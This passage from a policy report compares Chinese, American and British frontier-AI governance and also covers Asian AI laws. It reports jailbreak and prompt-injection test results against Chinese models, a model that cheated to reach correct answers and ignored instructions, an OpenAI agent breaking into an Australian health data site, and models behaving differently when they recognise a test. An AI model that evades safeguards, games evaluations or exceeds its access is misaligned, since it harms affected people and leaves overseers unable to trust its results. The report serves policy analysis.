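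Published safety frameworks are also mostly American. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing or updating fuller frameworks in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Zhipu, which made the same promise in Seoul as several of these companies, is not on that list.

Chinese research institutes have been more active than the companies. Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a roughly 100-page study in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. Clark was struck by how closely the laboratory's concerns and results resembled those of Western laboratories. Concordia AI has launched a platform that tracks models from 15 Chinese and Western developers for risks of cyberattack, biological and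 chemical weapons, and loss of control. In its announcement, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI criticizes developers' assessments of their own models for lacking common standards and independent checks.

CAICT also tests models, but it protects the companies from embarrassment. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, two of them as high risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI. It withheld most of the names, so a business choosing between the models could not tell which two were high risk.

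### What outside testers found

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is one of the most detailed public tests of a Chinese model. The testers downloaded the model, ran it on their own servers and compared its safeguards with those of American models as offered to the public. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious questions they asked about hacking, even when they used well-known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards). They then gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack but mentioned no harmful purpose, and it refused none.

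GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. No publicly known attack succeeded, and it resisted attacks designed for it for longer than other open-weight models did. CAISI is not a neutral tester, but its criticisms are more believable because it also reported the Chinese model's strengths.

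CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so it could still be more useful to a criminal than a more capable model that refuses.

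Other testers have tried to break through Chinese models' safeguards. The table compares three of these attempts, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) and *The Chinese AI Surge* (TechRepublic), which covers tests by the company Holistic AI.

| Tester | Chinese model | Result | Comparison | Interest in the result |
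|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Simple tricks got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time | The same tricks failed against safeguarded Claude models | They work for Anthropic, a competitor |
| FAR.AI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area | A trick that worked on the previous DeepSeek model still worked | None obvious; it is a research nonprofit |
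| Holistic AI, 2025 | MiniMax M2 and Kimi K2 | MiniMax M2 resisted 100% of attacks, Kimi K2 only 42% | Claude resisted 100%, GPT-4.5 97% | It sells AI testing and oversight to businesses |

The percentages are not comparable across rows, because each tester chose its own attacks. MiniMax's result still shows that a Chinese developer can build strong safeguards if it wants to. A CNAS commentary from August 2026 calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", which is too sweeping. Its author also wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers", so readers should expect the commentary to present the least flattering evidence.

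All these tests measure how well safeguards resist cleverly worded prompts. Stronger training would stop careless or unskilled users, but skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, so only withholding the weights would stop them.

### Two weeks in August

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. A Concordia AI researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (ChinaTechNews.com, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

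The weights went online on 28 August (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). Z.ai had used the delay to strengthen its protections, which included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

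Later tests showed that the company was right to worry. Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench at 54.4%, compared with the 57.2% CAISI had measured for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders that spring. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

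Irregular also found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This is a small example of the loss of control that Chinese officials warn about.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Japan is an American ally, but its institute has less to gain from this result than Anthropic does, and the finding agrees with Z.ai's own figures.

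Supporters of the release also have a good argument, which is that these models help people defend against attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July because the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in software that runs much of the internet. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, though they think its weak safeguards make attackers considerably stronger.

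The delay supports both readings. Two weeks is a real sacrifice when developers overtake each other every month, and Z.ai gave its reasons in public. But warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it, and Z.ai had had public shareholders since its Hong Kong listing in January. Its surprise at the model's abilities is also a little odd, since Axios reports that the company had trained it on hacking tasks to find vulnerabilities.

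American companies have restricted access for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration harms their business less than it would harm Z.ai's, because they already sell access to closed models, while an open-weight developer such as Z.ai attracts users by giving its model away. Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision, so it is only weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

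### The same test for American and British promises

American companies publish more about safety than Chinese ones, but the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that the American frameworks have "weak teeth". Some do not set numerical thresholds, provide for independent audits or specify who can stop a release. The institute praised Anthropic's testing and its plans for outside audits, but urged it to reverse part of its latest safety policy. SemiAnalysis's count covered only Chinese companies, so it does not show how many American models would have passed the same test. At least one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not have been counted as having results at launch.

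China does better on legal requirements for companies. No Chinese company made the top three in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), but its reviewers praised several practices that Chinese rules require. They thought duties to label AI content and report incidents, along with national technical standards, made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. California's law has since narrowed that gap for large American developers.

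The US government's record is no steadier than China's, since Trump scrapped the reporting duty that Biden had imposed on developers. Six companies have made promises under the White House accord, but the first deadlines have not yet arrived, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will keep them. Chinese developers have not been asked to make these promises.

Britain has kept the promise it made at Bletchley to build up safety testing, and UK AISI now produces some of the best public evidence on frontier models, including Chinese ones. But Labour has not produced the law it promised. Anyone who takes a missing law as proof that China is insincere would have to conclude the same about Britain.

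A gap between what a government says about frontier AI and what it requires of companies is normal in China, the US and the UK, so the gap alone is poor evidence of Chinese bad faith, although it is often cited as such. China's gap is more revealing in one respect, because its leaders face fewer obstacles to closing it. They do not have to win over an opposition party, and their internet regulator already has a test that companies must pass.

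### Evidence that would separate the two readings

On either reading, Xi would give speeches about human control and China would sign declarations that require no sacrifice. The events in the table would be harder to explain as public relations, because in each case China would lose customers, disclose secrets or accept embarrassment.

| Event | Why it would favour sincerity | Has it happened by early December 2026? |
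|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer withholds a model until tests show that it is safe to release | Safety would have outweighed market share | Only in part: Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks |
| China uses the incident channel to report an accident of its own | Beijing would have admitted a failure to a rival | Not as far as is publicly known |
| Beijing makes tests for dangerous abilities compulsory | Companies would have to act on their leaders' warnings | No |
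| A state institute publishes bad safety results for named Chinese models | Openness would have mattered more than national image | Not fully: CAICT has published results, but mostly without names |

An alert would be the most impressive of these, but it may be the hardest to observe. The two governments could keep it secret to avoid panic, and the absence of alerts might mean only that nothing serious has gone wrong. It would be more informative if an incident in China later became public and Beijing had not reported it.

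Compulsory tests would be much easier to see. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said that China's rules do not require regular attempts to break frontier models' safeguards, according to ChinAI. The system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on their reporting problems to the government in time. The US government treats its own companies in a similar way. The Chinese government shows much less trust over chatbot content, where it requires providers to update a list of banned words every week.

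It is too early to treat the missing tests as proof that the warnings are empty. TC260 published its most specific advice on loss of control only in September, and Chinese regulators have turned such advice into rules before. The planned mandatory standard for AI agents should give better evidence. If the final version keeps the emergency shutdown despite the industry's objections, the leaders' fear of losing control will have led to a real burden on companies. If regulators drop the shutdown or make it voluntary, the sceptics will have a better case than they do now.

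Open-weight models will be a harder test, because China wins many of its foreign users by giving models away. CNAS argues that Beijing may have to limit this openness as the models become more dangerous. If it did, outsiders would need to examine why, since a government might also withhold a powerful model from foreign rivals to keep an advantage. A rule that blocked the release of weights but let foreign experts examine the test results would be much more convincing evidence that the motive was safety.

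## Where the three governments disagree and what they could agree on

China, the United States and the United Kingdom all warn about the dangers of frontier AI, but none of them requires developers to pass a test for the worst ones. They disagree about which dangers count as safety issues, where to negotiate, whether companies should publish powerful models, and how much to trust each other. The rules they could agree on are mostly ones that each would want to follow anyway.

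| | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Yes in practice, for public services that could sway opinion | No | No |
| Who tests | The provider, then the internet regulator | The developer, and CAISI if the developer agrees | The developer, and UK AISI if the developer agrees |
| Which risks count | Mainly harmful and political content in binding rules; weapons and loss of control in guidance | Cyberattacks, weapons, and China taking the lead | Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control |
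| Legal force | Binding for public services, but not for frontier risks | Voluntary federal accord; binding law in California, and in New York from January 2027 | Existing laws on particular uses; no law on frontier models |
| Preferred forum | The UN, alongside WAICO and talks with Washington | Direct talks with China, and groups of allies | The G20 and a network of mostly allied institutes |

### Which risks count as safety

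*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The researchers read each one in its original language, so they did not depend on a translator's choice between "safety" and "security".

The researchers took their categories from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI rules, and added some of their own, including one for dangerous capabilities. They went through the documents line by line and labelled 430 quotations by the risk or AI governance method each one mentioned. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed in each category, and settled their differences by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of it showed different views.

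| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models and trying to break them; outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI content |
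| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are on matters hardly anyone would oppose. On dangerous capabilities, China and the US used similar words for different things. The Chinese institute CAICT tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but it classed this as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order addressed how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet.

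These two approaches can give opposite results for the same model. A chatbot that recites a textbook page on nerve agents fails a content test, even though a chemist would learn nothing new from it. A chatbot that helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure without ever naming a weapon is far more dangerous, but would probably pass the same test.

The comparison is also dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from the order that Trump has since revoked. The study left out Britain and US state laws, including California's. Chinese guidance has since expanded. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a standard and dropped the mention from a later draft, but its safety framework now covers both these weapons and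 models that resist shutdown.

Even an up-to-date comparison of wording could not show what officials do. Two governments can both call for "evaluation" while one checks models for banned political opinions and the other for hacking skill. A better test would be for CAISI and a Chinese laboratory to assess the same open-weight model separately and compare their findings. If both found it dangerous for the same reasons, that would show they agree in practice.

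Some differences would remain after any such exercise. Bessent says America's biggest AI risk is China getting ahead, while TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, so each side sees part of the other's strategy as a danger. The US and UK governments also will not accept that criticism of the Communist Party is a safety problem. The three governments can leave these differences out of a shared list, since they do not need a common definition of safety to agree that a chatbot should not help someone make anthrax.

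### The UN, the two powers or a coalition

In September 2026 a reporter suggested that China, which has long favoured the UN, was moving closer to the American model through its new dialogue with Washington. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should still be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The two channels are compatible as long as the dialogue deals with alerts and testing, but they would be harder to reconcile if Beijing and Washington began writing rules for other countries.

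Trump rejects any global regulation of AI, and said so again on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). His administration prefers to deal with Beijing directly and organise friendly countries separately. It leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains, and the G7 group of rich democracies has discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Britain works through its network of institutes and now hopes to use the G20, which includes China.

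So far, smaller groups seem to have agreed on more. The most specific promises on testing came from ministers who met in Seoul in 2024, without China, while the texts that nearly every country accepted require almost nothing. But a coalition without China can do little about Chinese open-weight models, which people in its member countries can download. Talks between the US and China include the countries with the strongest models but leave out everyone else those models might harm.

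Evidence will not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about who gets to decide. Dividing the work would be easier than resolving it. Urgent alerts need only a direct phone line between two governments, while testing methods need laboratories that can check each other's results. The UN or WAICO would be suited to training officials in poorer countries. The Brookings commentary on the US-China dialogue suggests that the dialogue could eventually grow into a wider network of specialists, provided that the network made no rules.

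The two forums can be compared fairly directly in 2027, when the UN dialogue meets in New York in May and the G20 leaders meet under British chairmanship in November. If China and the United States accepted independent checks on developers at the G20 after avoiding the subject at the UN, Britain's choice of forum would look right.

### Whether to publish the weights

American and Chinese policies on open-weight models are closer than one would expect from the arguments about them. Chinese developers publish most of their models. The United States does not restrict publication either, and the Trump administration praised open models for their "geostrategic value" in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Yet Xiao reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, so part of Washington's objection is to who publishes the weights.

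Outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission. American and Japanese government testers could download Z.ai's models and examine them in detail, whereas UK AISI reportedly did not get access to Anthropic's latest model. Competition from open models also keeps prices down. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics expects it to "transfer the gains of AI to the users", as quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

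Published weights cannot be recalled, and this matters more as Chinese developers catch up, because any dangerous ability that an American company withholds may appear sooner in a model that anyone can download. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the leading Chinese models about 15% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind by October. Benchmark scores overstate the ability of models trained to do well on them, and the gap in hacking ability may be wider.

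Police forces could help settle the matter by starting to count how often criminals use open-weight models for attacks they could not have carried out otherwise. It would also help to know whether developers can build safeguards that survive when someone modifies the model. Nobody knows how to do this yet, and Brookings recommends joint research on it. Brookings also warns Washington against using the safety talks to press China to give up open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

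Governments could agree more easily to delay the publication of model weights than to ban it. A developer would test a model for a short list of dangerous abilities and, if it found one, give defenders a fixed period to repair their software before publishing the weights. Z.ai has already done this once voluntarily. Two weeks is probably too short for hospitals and power companies, which often take months to install updates, but a longer wait would cost the developer more.

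### The accusation of copying

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers everywhere use it, often on their own models, to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models whose owners forbid it.

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk and used middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get round American bans on Chinese users. The agencies called distillation itself legitimate, but they described these campaigns as malicious and as the core of the companies' strategy, and said the Chinese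 government "likely" knew about them.

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that she had not read the reports, but that China's progress came from self-reliance (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and defended distillation as a common and neutral technique (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). It added that American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. Its point about American companies is weaker than it sounds, because many Chinese developers publish their models for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

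Chinese researchers' papers show that some copying took place. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to copy American models.

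The agencies' larger claims are less certain. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason China was catching up, but two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. The agencies also date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The dates may simply be wrong, but a Chinese official could use the error to cast doubt on the rest of the advisory.

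The dispute extends beyond business, since Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the output of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to another Reuters review in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. Xiao notes that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in it.

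The agencies' advice that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers could also interfere with safety testing. A Chinese laboratory that sent an American model thousands of automated safety questions would look much like a copier, and might publish false conclusions without knowing that the company had changed the answers. Any exchange on testing would need user accounts that both sides recognise.

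When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to the Reuters report. The US could test whether China will act by handing over its best evidence on one company, preferably evidence of false accounts and evaded blocks, which are harder to defend than distillation itself. If China did nothing about a strong case, its stated openness would look insincere. Other countries would have reason to doubt the accusation if the US never produced such a case.

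### What could work without trust

Given this level of suspicion, an agreement is more likely to last if a government gains by keeping its side even when the other cheats, and if cheating would probably be detected. The table applies both tests to the main candidates and to a more ambitious idea that would fail both.

| Possible rule | Does each side gain without trusting the other? | Would a breach come to light? |
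|---|---|---|
| Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Humans decide on major military action | Partly, because automation can bring speed | Unlikely |
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | Yes, for accidents | Often, once victims investigate |
| Shared testing methods | Yes, if each side holds back the most sensitive ones | Yes for open-weight models, seldom for closed ones |
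| Keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals | Yes | Sometimes |
| Limits on how capable models may become | No | Only with intrusive inspections |

Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons is a strong candidate for agreement, even though compliance is almost impossible to verify. Brookings points out that in Lima the United States and China negotiated only when and how to announce the policy, because each had its own reasons for following it. Britain could join them without giving anything up.

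Agreement on AI in major military action is harder. Bessent insists that human involvement has "nothing to do with competition" (Lawder and Chiacu), but a commander whose drones have to wait for human approval may lose to one whose drones do not. Udinmwen (2026) also points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

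CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) retells a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence report just in time and found that it was partly written by AI. People were in charge throughout, so boarding the ship would have complied with Bessent's rule that people be "involved", which may therefore require very little. A more useful rule would require commanders to know which parts of their intelligence came from AI. Each military could adopt this rule for its own protection without waiting for the other.

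Incident alerts are the best candidate for early progress, since the governments sending and receiving them both benefit. A government that stayed silent about an incident would often be found out, because victims investigate. Delays at its own companies may be a bigger obstacle than government secrecy. According to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data site in June 2026, but OpenAI didn't notice until August and didn't tell Australia until 10 September. A hotline could not have carried a warning in June because nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

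Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood the US-China channel was already working, but in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that the two sides could start with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public. The Australian case would suit this well, because officials could write the alert that should have gone out and see where they disagreed without revealing secrets.

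Shared testing methods would take longer. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at the same event that the two sides compare how they test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how they build test environments that a model cannot escape. If a model can fool a laboratory's tests, the laboratory needs better ones whatever its rivals do. Sharing these methods would also reveal less than sharing methods for measuring hacking or biological skills, which could show a rival how to draw those skills out of a model.

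Americans could check Chinese safety claims more easily than the reverse. They can download a Chinese model and repeat a Chinese test, but Chinese scientists usually can't do the same with an American one, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. UK AISI could in principle test closed models and report to both sides, but the Chinese government would worry about Britain's intelligence ties with the US. Both sides also have to send the right people to talks. Brookings thinks the 2024 Geneva talks drifted towards trade because the US sent technical experts and China sent political officials.

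Xiao suggests that the two countries try to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals by naming critical infrastructure that deserves special protection and drawing up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. But the surest way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is to withhold its weights, which raises the dispute over open models again.

China and the United States could start with steps that avoid their disagreements. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries worry about theft of model weights, so they could compare ways of protecting closed models. They could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would make it harder to turn a chatbot's advice into a pathogen. Inspectors could check compliance by placing decoy orders.

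Xiao thinks progress also depends on the political mood, and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit even though the United States tightened its chip controls that week. But presidents can keep talking through a quarrel more easily than scientists can. Xiao says researchers need to know that attending a technical meeting won't make it harder for them to travel or work with foreign colleagues later.

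Limits on the models themselves are much further off. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom Brookings quotes, wants safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. Comparing tests could supply some of that data. But a government that kept to a limit while its rival secretly exceeded it would lose a lead it considers vital, and neither China nor the US has publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres.

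## What an Asian company must do to serve several markets

A Singapore firm that sells one chatbot in Shanghai, Seoul, Hanoi, London and California already has to obey five sets of rules. Most of these rules require little of an ordinary business, because the heaviest duties fall on the few developers that train frontier models. But a single product cannot satisfy every market's rules on political content, personal data and access to American models.

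### What brings a company under a country's rules

The location of the users usually matters more than the location of the company. South Korea's AI Basic Act explicitly covers foreign firms whose systems may affect users in Korea, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. Vietnam's law applies to foreign organisations "participating in artificial intelligence activities in Viet Nam", according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's translation. China's 2023 Measures also cover services offered from abroad to the public in mainland China.

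A company's duties depend on its role. Under the Vietnamese law, a developer builds, trains or fine-tunes a model, a provider puts a system into use under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its business. One company can be all three. A firm that puts its brand on somebody else's model is a provider.

The amount of computation used to train a model matters mainly for the strictest rules. South Korea, California and New York all set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, which excludes nearly every Asian company. The system's purpose matters much more to ordinary companies, since the same model may be low-risk when it tracks parcels and high-risk when it decides who gets a loan.

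Separate laws cover personal data, often with larger fines than the AI laws. A company could meet every AI rule in Vietnam and still break the law by sending its chat records to a server in Singapore without the required paperwork. Ownership can matter too. Anthropic does not serve Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate, and the American chip rule of November 2026 requires data centres to check a customer's ultimate parent company.

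### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the act made the country the first to set formal safety requirements for frontier systems. It regulates only the most powerful models, "high-impact" uses, and generative AI.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company with a very powerful model may have to identify, assess and reduce the model's risks. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, guidance from the US Commerce Department, lists criteria that include training with more than 10²⁶ operations, use of the latest technology, and a potentially broad effect on people's basic rights. Companies whose AI has high-impact uses, such as hiring and loan screening, need a risk management plan, human oversight and records. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development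 of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation of the act as first passed, also lists the assessment of school pupils as a high-impact use. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that a very powerful model used to screen loans could fall under both sets of duties.

The rules on generative AI affect far more companies. A provider must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and may also have to label what the system produces. Under official guidance, a logo or pop-up can be enough for content that stays inside a service, but images, video or audio that people can download and share should have clearer labels. The science ministry released a revised version of the guidance on 27 January, five days after the act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*.

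A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three tests in the International Trade Administration's summary:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

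The duty may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order to suspend or correct its service. The representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports.

Failing to notify users or appoint a representative can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, about US$21,000, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in serious cases such as a death or a violation of human rights, so other fines are unlikely before late January 2027. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, written before the act took effect, criticised the delay and quoted official documents that described it as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism is fair with regard to fines, and US$21,000 will not deter a large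 company even after the delay ends. But the ministry can also suspend an unsafe service, which would hurt a company much more.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is still changing. Legislators amended it before it took effect, and further amendments followed on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), published beforehand, describes these as mostly promoting AI in public services and widening support for people who struggle to use it. 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026) reports that on 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided to revise this act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security.

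Ten days later, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, complained that it was still unclear who has which duties, and that victims had no proper way to get compensation when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A chatbot supplier and the shop that uses its product may each assume that the other will post the notice.

South Korea has borrowed rules from several places. Its threshold for powerful models matches California's, and its labelling duties resemble China's, but it does not require companies to get approval before they launch.

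### Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, takes many of its concepts from the European Union's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems, and before launching a medium- or high-risk system, they must prepare a file on it and notify the science ministry.

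Vietnam's notification procedure looks like China's filing procedure but is much lighter. The notification is a self-declaration, and an online portal automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). No official has to approve the system first, but the ministry can inspect it later and suspend it if the declaration was dishonest.

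High-risk systems also need an assessment of whether they meet the law's requirements. An outside body must assess some systems, while providers can assess the others themselves. The official list, in force since 15 August, contains 46 kinds of system in six sectors, 31 of them in transport. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) notes that a system in one of these sectors is high-risk only if it fits a specific description. In banking, for example, the list covers systems that carry out high-value transactions or grant credit without a person's approval.

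In Vietnam, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate anyone the system harms, even if everyone followed the rules, and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. A Vietnamese hospital should therefore settle who pays before it signs a contract. Important applications in essential sectors may also have to run on the country's national AI infrastructure if the prime minister lists them, which could rule out a model that runs only on an American company's servers.

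A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact in Vietnam, and if outside certification is compulsory, it needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative. *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Japanese law firm Atsumi & Sakai, notes that the main decree does not specify whether it covers an overseas company that supplies Vietnamese customers directly. But the law lists "provision" among the activities it regulates, so such a company would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

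In Vietnam, companies with systems already running had to submit a notice and a transition plan through the portal by the end of June, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. But the portal opened only on 28 August, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). Systems that were running before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply with the law itself, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

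The penalties are also incomplete. A decree on the digital technology industry introduces fines of up to 200 million dong (about US$7,700) from 22 December 2026, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). The decree may not cover every duty in the AI law, which removed the AI chapter from the older digital technology law.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, contains no fines. Companies are to make an effort to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and then give advice. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business provide the practical detail. A company selling a chatbot in Osaka doesn't have to file anything under the act, but it must still obey Japanese law on privacy, copyright and consumer protection. Japan's approach is close to Britain's,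 and both countries have a government institute that tests models.

Singapore has no general AI law either. It has published voluntary frameworks for AI in general (2019), generative AI (2024) and AI agents (January 2026). Its AI Verify toolkit lets a company test its own system against a set of principles and show the results to customers. The binding rules are in other laws, such as the Personal Data Protection Act and a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates. This approach, too, closely resembles Britain's, since both governments rely on testing and existing regulators.

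### Elsewhere in Asia

| Place | Main text on AI | How far it binds companies |
|---|---|---|
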